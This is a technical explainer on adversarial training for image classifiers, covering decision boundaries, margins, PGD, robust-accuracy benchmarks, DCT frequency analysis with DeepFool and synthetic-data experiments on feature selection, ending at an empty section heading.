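# How adversarial training uses boundary sensitivity and invariance to make classifiers robust

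## Decision boundaries, margins and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers and other machine-learning models to resist inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. It alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the classifier's current error, and trains on the altered version. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the idea in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), and Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Wang, Ye and colleagues report in *Robust Alignment* (2026) that most other proposed defences failed once attackers adapted to them, and they still count adversarial training among the most effective methods.

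Adversarial training changes pixels by only a few per cent of their brightness range, yet it produces a classifier very different from an ordinary one. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) proposed a geometric explanation based on two properties of neural networks. The networks form decision boundaries only along features that separate the classes, and small shifts of the training samples can change which features they use.

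### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet is a much larger collection with a thousand classes. Researchers usually scale its images to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 dimensions. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and programs commonly divide them by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1, which is why papers often use fractions such as 8/255.

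Given an image $x$, a neural network computes one score for each of $L$ classes. These scores are the logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_L(x)$, and the classifier's answer $F(x)$ is the class with the highest one:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

If a classifier gives an image logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for ship, it predicts cat. Only the differences between logits affect the prediction, so adding ten to all three doesn't change it.

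The logits depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it (often many millions), and training consists of setting them. For this one needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class $y$:

$$\ell(f(x), y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

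For the three scores above, the loss is 0.35 if the picture shows a cat and 1.35 if it shows a dog. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of labelled images and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training runs for many epochs.

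The decision boundary between two classes $k$ and $\ell$ is the set of inputs at which their logits tie. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{B}_{k,\ell}(f) = \{x : f_k(x) - f_\ell(x) = 0\}.$$

A tie between two classes affects the answer only when they are the two highest-scoring classes. If an image scores far higher for cat, a tie between dog and ship does not matter. With two classes and two input dimensions, the boundary is a curve. With 3,072 input dimensions, it is a surface of 3,071 dimensions. The network's weights determine where the boundary lies, and those weights depend on the training images and the training procedure.

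### Margins, norms and adversarial examples

The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. To define it, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues start from the minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the classifier's answer:

$$\delta(x) = \arg\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x + \delta) \neq F(x).$$

The margin is the length of that change, $\|\delta(x)\|_2$.

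For example, suppose that a classifier's inputs have two coordinates and that the difference between its two logits is $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. The boundary is the straight line where $g$ equals zero. At the point (2, 1), $g$ equals 5, so the classifier picks the first class. The shortest path from this point to the boundary is perpendicular to the line, and its length is $|g(x)|$ divided by the length of the vector (3, 4), or 5/5 = 1. The path ends at (1.4, 0.2), where the two logits are equal. No such formula exists for a deep network, because its boundary curves in ways that one cannot work out by inspecting the weights, so researchers have to search for the nearest crossing with an algorithm.

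The length of a change depends on the norm, which is the rule used to measure it. This literature mostly uses two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. In the example, the $\ell_2$ margin is 1, but the $\ell_\infty$ margin is 5/7, about 0.71, because lowering both coordinates by that amount reaches the line.

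The gap between the two measures becomes very large in high dimensions. Take a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images in which each of the 3,072 weights has the same magnitude $m$. Moving one colour value across its full range, from 0 to 1, changes the score difference by $m$. Shifting every value by only 8/255, each in the direction that favours the wrong class, changes the difference by about $96m$, which can be enough to change the predicted class.

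An image altered in this way is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published the first ones for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), using perturbations too small for people to notice. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example within a given distance exactly when its margin, measured in the same norm, is no larger than that distance. So where adversarial examples are easy to find, the decision boundary passes very close to the images.

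The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change that an attacker may make. On CIFAR-10 the two usual budgets are 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Under the $\ell_2$ budget, an attacker can change one colour value by half its full range if all the others stay fixed. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker cannot do that but can change all 3,072 values at once by about 3% of their range, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

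### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an opponent has done its worst to every image. The objective, as Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set it out, has two nested parts:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x + \delta), y\big) \right).$$

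The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, among those whose $p$-norm is within the budget $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images $x$ and their labels $y$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when it serves as an attack. It uses the same kind of gradient as ordinary training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, give the update for the $\ell_\infty$ norm as

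$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'_t}\, \ell(f(x'_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering a colour value would increase the loss, and every value moves by the same step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value that has left the budget back within it.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) uses five PGD steps of size 2/255 inside a budget of 4/255 for training on ImageNet. In each training step, the program draws a batch of labelled images and holds the weights fixed while it perturbs the images. If raising a colour value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, increases the loss, the first PGD step takes it to 102 and the second to 104. A third step upward would reach 106, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 104. If changes elsewhere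 in the image have meanwhile reversed the sign of the gradient, the third step lowers the value to 102 instead. Each PGD step updates all 150,528 values of each image at the same time. After the fifth PGD step, the program computes the loss on the perturbed batch with the original labels and updates the weights to reduce it.

The most damaging perturbation changes as the network's weights change, so the standard procedure computes new adversarial examples in every epoch. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the ten-step version common on CIFAR-10 multiplies the computation roughly elevenfold. A widely used variant, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions before and after the perturbation.

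Adversarial training can fail to make a classifier robust if the inner search for adversarial examples is shortened to save computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) examines networks trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks that take a single gradient step. A network trained against the simplest of these, with perturbations limited to 12/255, became resistant to the one-step attack but to little else. It correctly classified 80.23% of unperturbed test images and 0.00% of images under a strong attack.

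### Standard and robust accuracy

An adversarially trained classifier's standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them within a set limit.

Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a stated budget. At a budget of zero it equals standard accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Between these extremes robust accuracy falls steeply. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, models trained anew for each budget with one single-step method reached 76.14% at 2/255 and 32.13% at 12/255. Robust accuracy also depends on the norm. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*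 (2025), report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 86.06% for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, with the same architecture and attack.

The attack is the least obvious of the three conditions. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Evaluators therefore search harder than trainers do. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), for example, takes two PGD steps per image in training and 40 in evaluation. Even a long PGD search can overestimate robustness. At 8/255, the single-step method just mentioned scored 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack, a suite of four complementary attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Some of these attacks use the network's gradients, while others use only its outputs.

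Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that compares defences on one scale by applying AutoAttack to all entries. In late 2020 it listed a defence from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with a standard accuracy of 93.79% but a robust accuracy of only 0.26%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The best robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Both results come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which takes a network that has already been adversarially trained and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their mean. The table compares these results with earlier ones, all under AutoAttack.

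| Classifier | Dataset and budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leaderboard's best, late 2020 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
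| MeanSparse, 2024 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) has since reported a higher ImageNet accuracy of 71.54% under AutoAttack, but its abstract does not state the norm or the perturbation budget, so the figure cannot be compared with 62.12%.

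Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from using larger networks and more data with the same min-max idea. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on only the original CIFAR-10 images, it reached 56.85% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD. The same network reached 73.77% when an image generator supplied nine-tenths of the training data. Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy somewhat.

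As the first two rows of the table show, AutoAttack found a misclassified image within 8/255 of every test image that the ordinary network classified correctly, so the decision boundary lay within that distance of all of them. Madry and colleagues' network, trained on images that a person could hardly tell from the originals, withstood the same attack on 44% of the test images. On ImageNet, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed that such training increased the margin most in directions in which it had already been much larger than the training perturbations, so the training did more than push the boundary back by about the width of the perturbation budget. Why does changing the training images by a hardly visible amount change the classifier so much?

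## The proposed mechanism and how it is measured

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues began with two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The ordinary version classified 76.15% of unperturbed test images correctly. The other version, which was adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, classified 57.90% of them correctly and had a robust accuracy of 35.16%. A perturbation of length 3, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, changes each by about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

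For both networks, they measured how far an image lay from the decision boundary when the perturbation could contain only coarse patterns, and again when it could contain only very fine ones. In the ordinary network, the boundary was much farther away for fine patterns, and much too far for a training perturbation made only of fine patterns to reach. Adversarial training nevertheless increased the distance most for these patterns.

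### Image frequency

The frequency of a pattern is the rate at which its brightness varies across the image. Smooth shading has a low frequency, and fine grain has a high one. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, each with its own frequency. For an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, the pattern with index $(i, j)$ has at pixel $(m, n)$ a value proportional to

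$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi i (2m+1)}{2H}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi j (2n+1)}{2W}\right).$$

Pattern (0, 0) is a uniform grey. The brightness alternates between light and dark more often from top to bottom as $i$ rises, and more often from left to right as $j$ rises. In a 224 by 224 image, the last pattern, (223, 223), resembles a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel.

The weights of the patterns are the DCT coefficients. For an image of two pixels, they are the sum and the difference of the pixel values, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 give coefficients of about 0.707 and 0.141. The squares of the pixel values add up to 0.52, and so do the squares of the coefficients. These two sums are equal for images of any size, because the patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation is therefore the same in pixels as in DCT coefficients.

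One can arrange the coefficients in a table with the lowest frequencies at the top left and the highest at the bottom right. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the coarse perturbations used only the 8 by 8 block in the top left corner, and the fine ones used only the 8 by 8 block in the bottom right.

### The four claims

The explanation that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proposed consists of four claims, each of which an experiment could contradict.

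1. Networks form decision boundaries only along discriminative features, the directions or patterns in the training data that help to tell the classes apart. A nearby boundary in a direction that carries no information about the class would count against this.
2. Networks are nearly invariant in every other direction, so that even a large movement along it leaves the prediction unchanged. This tendency is the invariance bias. It would be doubtful if the boundary were only slightly farther away in uninformative directions than in informative ones.
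3. Small shifts of the training samples can change which features a network uses. This is the sensitivity to sample position. The evidence would be against it if slightly shifted samples always produced nearly the same boundary, or if two training runs on identical samples differed just as much.
4. Adversarial training works through the other three properties. Its perturbations hide some discriminative features, the network stops using them, and the boundary recedes in those directions by much more than the samples moved. It would count against this if the boundary receded only by about the length of the perturbations, or if it receded far in directions whose features the network still used.

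Taken literally, the first two claims are equivalent, since a boundary that forms only along discriminative features cannot exist anywhere else. In practice, invariance is a matter of degree. Even a linear classifier trained on a finite sample gives random noise a little weight, so it has a distant boundary in the noise directions. The experiments therefore have to show that the boundary is much farther away in uninformative directions than in informative ones, but not that it is infinitely far.

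The claims are consistent with a network ignoring some discriminative features in its data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, may leave useful high-frequency information unused. So a distant boundary shows that the network ignores a direction, but the data may still contain useful information there.

Adversarial training is hard to test because its perturbations can alter all frequencies at once. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked whether the results would be similar if the training perturbations contained no high frequencies. If the boundary still moved away from the samples in high-frequency directions, then moving the samples in some directions must have changed the boundary in others. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the perturbations already had hardly any high-frequency content, although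 the procedure did not exclude it.

### The directional margin

Testing these claims requires measuring the distance to the boundary in chosen directions. The directional margin of an image $x$, written $\|\delta_\mathcal{S}(x)\|_2$, is its margin when the perturbation must stay within a subspace $\mathcal{S}$, a set of allowed directions and all their combinations. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains every direction, this is the ordinary margin. Removing directions cannot shorten the shortest path to the boundary, so an image's directional margin is never smaller than its ordinary margin.

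For a linear classifier the directional margin has a simple formula. Suppose that the sign of $w \cdot x$ decides between two classes. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by $w \cdot \delta$, and if $\delta$ must stay within $\mathcal{S}$, only the part of $w$ that lies in $\mathcal{S}$ has any effect. That part is the projection $P_\mathcal{S} w$. The score changes fastest along the projection, by $\|P_\mathcal{S} w\|_2$ per unit of distance, and it has to change by $|w \cdot x|$ to reach zero. Hence

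$$\|\delta_\mathcal{S}(x)\|_2 = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|P_\mathcal{S} w\|_2}.$$

If $w = (2, 0.1)$ and $x = (1, 0)$, then $w \cdot x = 2$. The margin is $2/2 = 1$ along the first axis and $2/0.1 = 20$ along the second. The ordinary margin is $2/\sqrt{4.01} \approx 0.999$, close to the first-axis margin because the shortest path to the boundary runs almost entirely along that axis.

Halving the second weight to 0.05 doubles the margin along the second axis to 40 but raises the ordinary margin by less than 0.001. A slight change in the classifier can therefore greatly increase an already large directional margin while adding almost nothing to robustness against unrestricted attacks.

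This also affects how to interpret the ResNet-50 result. If adversarial training doubled every directional margin, the largest margins would show the largest absolute increases. In the example, the first axis would gain 1 and the second would gain 20. A larger proportional increase at high frequencies is therefore better evidence than a larger absolute increase that the network has stopped using features there. CIFAR-10 is a clearer case than ImageNet because the ordinary network's margins were roughly even across frequencies before adversarial training raised the high-frequency ones most.

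### Searching for the boundary with DeepFool

Deep networks have no such formula, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated the networks' margins with DeepFool, an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. DeepFool approximates the network as linear near the current point, moves to where the boundary would be if the network were linear, and repeats the calculation from there.

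Let $c$ be the class that the network assigns to the original image. At the current point $x_t$, the algorithm computes for each other class $k$ the score difference $g_k(x_t) = f_k(x_t) - f_c(x_t)$, which is negative as long as $c$ is ahead of $k$. It also computes the gradient $\nabla g_k(x_t)$ with respect to the pixels. If $g_k$ were linear, the boundary with class $k$ would lie at a distance of $|g_k(x_t)| / \|\nabla g_k(x_t)\|_2$. DeepFool selects the class for which this distance is smallest and takes the step

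$$r_t = \frac{|g_k(x_t)|}{\|\nabla g_k(x_t)\|_2^2}\, \nabla g_k(x_t).$$

It then checks the network's answer at the new point. If the answer is still $c$, the algorithm computes new gradients and takes another step. Once the answer changes, the sum of the steps is the perturbation, and its length is the estimate of the margin.

In a search along a single direction, for example, the original class might lead its rival by $(t-2)^2 - 1$ after a movement of $t$. The lead is 3 at the start and falls to zero at $t = 1$, so the true margin is 1. The initial slope is −4, so the first step has length 3/4. At $t = 0.75$ the lead is 0.5625 and the slope is −2.5, so the second step has length 0.225. A third step brings the point to about 0.9997, and a slight push past the boundary changes the class.

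The subspace version projects each gradient onto $\mathcal{S}$ before using it to choose the class and compute the step. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derived this projected step for linear classifiers, for which it reaches the boundary in a single step. With DCT patterns, the projection is easy to compute. The program transforms the gradient into DCT coefficients, sets those outside the chosen block to zero, and transforms the result back into pixels.

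Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues let the perturbed colour values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because they wanted to measure the distance to the boundary and did not need displayable images. A large margin may therefore end at a point that no image file could represent.

### Frequency blocks and random subspaces

To compare frequencies, they moved a square block along the diagonal of the DCT table from the lowest frequencies to the highest, and measured the directional margin of each test image at each position. They used 1,000 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 500 for ImageNet. Measurements on a grid that also included off-diagonal blocks showed similar trends.

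The table gives the size of the blocks. $D$ is the number of dimensions of an image, and $S$ is the number of dimensions in a block, counting all its patterns in every colour channel. The last column is the ratio of directional to ordinary margin expected if the block had no special relation to the classifier.

| Dataset | $D$ | Block | Shift between blocks | $S$ | $\sqrt{D/S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
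| MNIST | 784 | 8 × 8 | 1 | 64 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8 × 8 | 2 | 192 | 4 |
| ImageNet, sliding block | 150,528 | 16 × 16 | 16 | 768 | 14 |
| ImageNet, corner blocks | 150,528 | 8 × 8 | none | 192 | 28 |

The paper's text and diagram describe the blocks as full squares, but its formula lists only the patterns on the diagonal of each square. If the program followed the formula, $S$ would be 8 or 16 times smaller and the expected ratios about 3 or 4 times larger.

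The factor $\sqrt{D/S}$ arises because a unit vector projected onto a random $S$-dimensional subspace of the $D$-dimensional space has squared length $S/D$ on average. By the linear formula, the directional margin is then about $\sqrt{D/S}$ times the ordinary margin. For example, it is about ten times as large when the random subspace has a hundredth of the dimensions.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for a two-class linear classifier and a random subspace of at least 250 dimensions, the squared ratio is between 0.8 and 1.3 times $D/S$ with a probability above 70%. They proved a similar result for boundaries with small curvature, and the curvature must be smaller for smaller subspaces. They also measured the ratio on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted value, even when the subspace had only a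 hundredth as many dimensions as the input.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the inverse factor, $\sqrt{S/D}$, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), a thesis by one of the coauthors, repeats it. The inverse can't be right, because a factor below 1 would make the boundary closer when the perturbation has fewer directions available.

Random subspaces hide the differences between directions because each mixes informative and uninformative directions in about the same proportion. Each therefore contains roughly the same share of the gradient and gives a similar margin. A DCT block can contain much more or much less than an equal share of the gradient if the network relies on some frequencies and ignores others. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT patterns with random perpendicular directions for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10,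 the margins were of the same order of magnitude in every block.

### Objections to the measurement

Another NeurIPS referee who reviewed the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked whether the pattern might be an artefact of DeepFool. DeepFool's error could depend on how discriminative a direction is, and a different attack might give different results. The referee also doubted that the real-image experiments established causation. After the authors replied, the referee raised the paper's rating but still had some concerns about confounding factors.

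Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose DeepFool because it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. PGD limits perturbations to a fixed maximum size, so it does not measure a margin directly. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack also seeks small perturbations, but it takes much more computation and is harder to tune. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say such methods generally find perturbations very similar to DeepFool's, though they report no comparison within separate frequency blocks.

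DeepFool gives an upper bound on the margin, because any perturbation that changes the class is at least as long as the margin. This bound can be loose. Suppose the original class leads by $4 - t^2$ along some direction and the image lies at $t = 1$. The boundary is at $t = 2$, a distance of 1. The lead at the image is 3 and the slope is −2, so DeepFool takes a step of 1.5. This step changes the class, and DeepFool records a margin of 1.5.

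The error may well be largest where the measured margin is large, because a weak gradient produces a long step, over which the boundary can depart further from the linear estimate. A small measured margin is reliable evidence of a nearby boundary, but a large one is weaker evidence that the boundary is far away, and the claim of near-invariance depends on large margins. Fawzi and colleagues found close agreement between measured and predicted margins using a search similar to DeepFool, but this doesn't rule out the error, because random subspaces average over good and bad directions.

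DeepFool's error probably makes the measured growth in margin from adversarial training smaller than the true growth. Modas tested SparseFool, an attack that also relies on a linear approximation of the boundary, on CIFAR-10. It took an average of 0.69 seconds per image on an ordinary network and 0.3 seconds on an adversarially trained one, a difference he attributed to the flatter boundary of the adversarially trained network. If DeepFool is likewise more accurate on a flatter boundary, it overestimates the ordinary network's margins more than the adversarially trained network's.

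*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check using a different search method. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers used a general-purpose optimiser to find the nearest boundary point, then the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions, keeping the perturbed images within the valid colour range. Perturbations of length 0.25 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.91% in the first direction and 10.48% in the tenth. For an adversarially trained network, the accuracies were 79.93% and 90.83%.

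So the margin grows in many directions at once, and this finding does not depend on DeepFool. But Paiton and colleagues selected their directions by closeness to the boundary, not by frequency, so the result does not test whether high-frequency margins grow most. Their distances are also upper bounds. A lower bound requires formal verification, a proof that no perturbation below a certain length changes the network's classification.

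A third referee of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues thought its main limitation was that the DCT was the only source of directions on real images. They justify the choice in the paper by the DCT's long use in image processing, where it comes close to the transform that makes an image's coefficients uncorrelated. Earlier studies of robustness at different frequencies had also used the DCT, partly because it avoids the complex numbers of the Fourier transform. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues accept that directions better matched to the features would probably separate small margins from large ones more sharply, but such directions are hard to find when nobody knows the features in advance.

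One basis that reveals the difference is enough to show that a network is far more sensitive in some directions than in others. Identifying the features the network uses is harder. A DCT block with a small margin contains something the network uses, but this may be only part of a particular shape or texture spread over many frequencies.

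## Experiments on synthetic data

Nobody knows all the features that distinguish the classes in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues began with artificial data in which they chose every informative direction. In one dataset, a single direction carries information and the other 99 are noise, which tests whether a network ignores noise. In another, two directions carry information and either is enough to separate the classes, which shows what makes a network choose one feature over the other.

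### One informative direction

Each sample in the single-feature dataset has 100 coordinates and a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate depends only on the label, and the other 99 are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$:

$$x = U\,(\epsilon y,\; z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_{99}).$$

Here $\epsilon$, stated as 5, is the size of the feature, not a perturbation budget. The matrix $U$ is a random rotation applied to the whole dataset, so the feature lies along a direction $u_1$ that mixes all 100 input values. Without the rotation, the feature would occupy a single input value, and a network biased towards single input values might find it more easily.

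The network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. It had ten hidden layers of 500 units and about 2.3 million weights, giving it ample capacity to fit the noise in the 10,000 training samples. After 500 epochs it classified every test sample correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then measured the directional margins of 1,000 samples. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss. The table gives the median margins, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

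| Allowed directions | Dimensions | Network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature, $u_1$ | 1 | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| All noise directions | 99 | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 (36.7–39.92) |
| A random subspace of the noise | 3 | 102.0 (30.68–229.5) | 192.98 (184.95–201.16) |
| A random subspace of the whole space | 3 | 27.90 (17.21–80.61) | 12.08 (11.57–12.59) |

In the three noise directions, the network's boundary was 102 away, about 40 times as far as along the feature. Noise in these directions typically has a length of about 1.7, so ordinary noise would never carry a sample that far.

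The network was less invariant when a perturbation could combine all 99 noise directions. The median margin fell from 102 to 12.36, only about a quarter more than the typical length (about 10) of the noise already in a sample. Much of this drop comes from the number of directions. For a linear classifier, having 33 times as many directions would shrink the margin by a factor of about $\sqrt{33}$, or 5.7, and the measured factor was 8.3. Random noise of length 12.36 would still almost never change the class, because only a carefully chosen combination of directions can reach the decision boundary within that distance.

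The printed definition does not match the first row of the table. It puts the classes at +5 and −5 along the feature, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from the samples. But both classifiers have median distances close to 2.5, and the paper describes the network's median as $\epsilon/2$. The numbers fit classes at +2.5 and −2.5, with $\epsilon$ as the distance between them. The discrepancy changes the scale of the experiment but not the comparison between directions.

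Logistic regression was even more invariant to the noise than the network was, so the invariance is not unique to deep learning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that any classification method ought to have this property, but that the existence of adversarial examples gives reason to doubt that neural networks do. In this experiment, however, the network's nearest boundary still lay in the one informative direction, even though the network had far more weights than there were samples.

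### Why the noise margins are finite

The noise margins stay finite because some noise coordinates in a finite sample happen to correlate slightly with the labels, and the classifier gives them a little weight. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a linear classifier $w \cdot x$ that starts from $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step to raise $y\,(w \cdot x)$ on every sample. Its weights are then the sum of all the samples, each multiplied by its label:

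$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i.$$

Each sample adds the same positive amount to the weight on the feature, so with 10,000 samples and classes at ±2.5, that weight is 25,000. In a noise coordinate, the contributions are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel, which leaves a weight of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. For three noise coordinates, the weight vector has a length of about 173.

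A typical sample has a score of $25{,}000 \times 2.5 = 62{,}500$. By the linear formula for the directional margin, it lies $62{,}500/173 \approx 360$ from the boundary in the three noise directions. The general result for a noise subspace $\mathcal{S}$ of $S$ dimensions is

$$\frac{\|\delta_{u_1}(x)\|_2^2}{\|\delta_{\mathcal{S}}(x)\|_2^2} \sim \frac{\sigma^2}{N\epsilon^2}\,\chi^2_S,$$

where $\chi^2_S$ is the distribution of the sum of $S$ squared standard normal numbers and $\epsilon$ is the distance of each class from the midpoint. (The paper's proposition prints the factor as $N\sigma^2$, but its proof arrives at the one given here.) The noise margin grows with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data doubles it. Logistic regression had a noise margin of 193 instead of 360, so its 500 epochs of training gave the noise about twice as much relative weight as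 a single step would.

This calculation explains why the margin is finite, but not why the network's margins vary so much from sample to sample. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the two margins is the same for every sample. The logistic regression results agree with this, staying within about 4% of the median in every row. The network's margins in the three noise directions range from 31 to 230. A flat boundary fitted to finite data cannot produce that spread, so the network's boundary must be curved. DeepFool's errors may add to the variation.

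### Two features that each separate the classes

The two-feature dataset keeps the linear feature along $u_1$, with the classes at $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, but makes it small. Along a perpendicular direction $u_2$, the two classes alternate:

$$x_2 = \begin{cases} \rho k & \text{if } y = +1 \\ \rho\left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) & \text{if } y = -1 \end{cases} \qquad k \in \{-3, \dots, 2\}.$$

With $\rho = 20$, the positive samples form groups at −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 along $u_2$, and the negative samples form groups at −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. Noise fills the other 98 directions. A network can separate the classes with one straight cut across $u_1$, which leaves a margin of $\epsilon$. It can also separate them with eleven cuts across $u_2$, each halfway between neighbouring groups. These groups are 10 apart, so the margin is 5.

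Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the same kind of perceptron from scratch for a range of values of $\epsilon$. Every network classified all the test samples correctly, so the feature it used could be identified only from its margins. Below $\epsilon = 0.2$, the network almost ignored the linear feature, and its predictions alternated along $u_2$. Above 0.5, it separated the classes with the linear feature alone. The alternating pattern would have classified the samples equally well at any value of $\epsilon$, so classifying them did not require the change. Moving each sample by about 0.3 was enough to replace eleven decision boundaries with one, in a dataset 110 units wide.

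The switch does not look like a chance difference between training runs, because training above the threshold always ended in the linear solution. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, cannot explain it either, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used neither this nor any other explicit regularisation when they trained networks on synthetic data.

Samples far from the boundary have much less influence on it. In another experiment, the researchers trained the perceptron on points from concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 3 in one class and radii 4 and 5 in the other. The boundary's average radius was 3.47 after training on all four spheres and 3.50 after training without the farthest samples, at radii 1 and 5. Training without the nearest samples, at radii 3 and 4, moved the boundary to 2.75, and accuracy at those radii was 54.8%.

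### The straight-path conjecture

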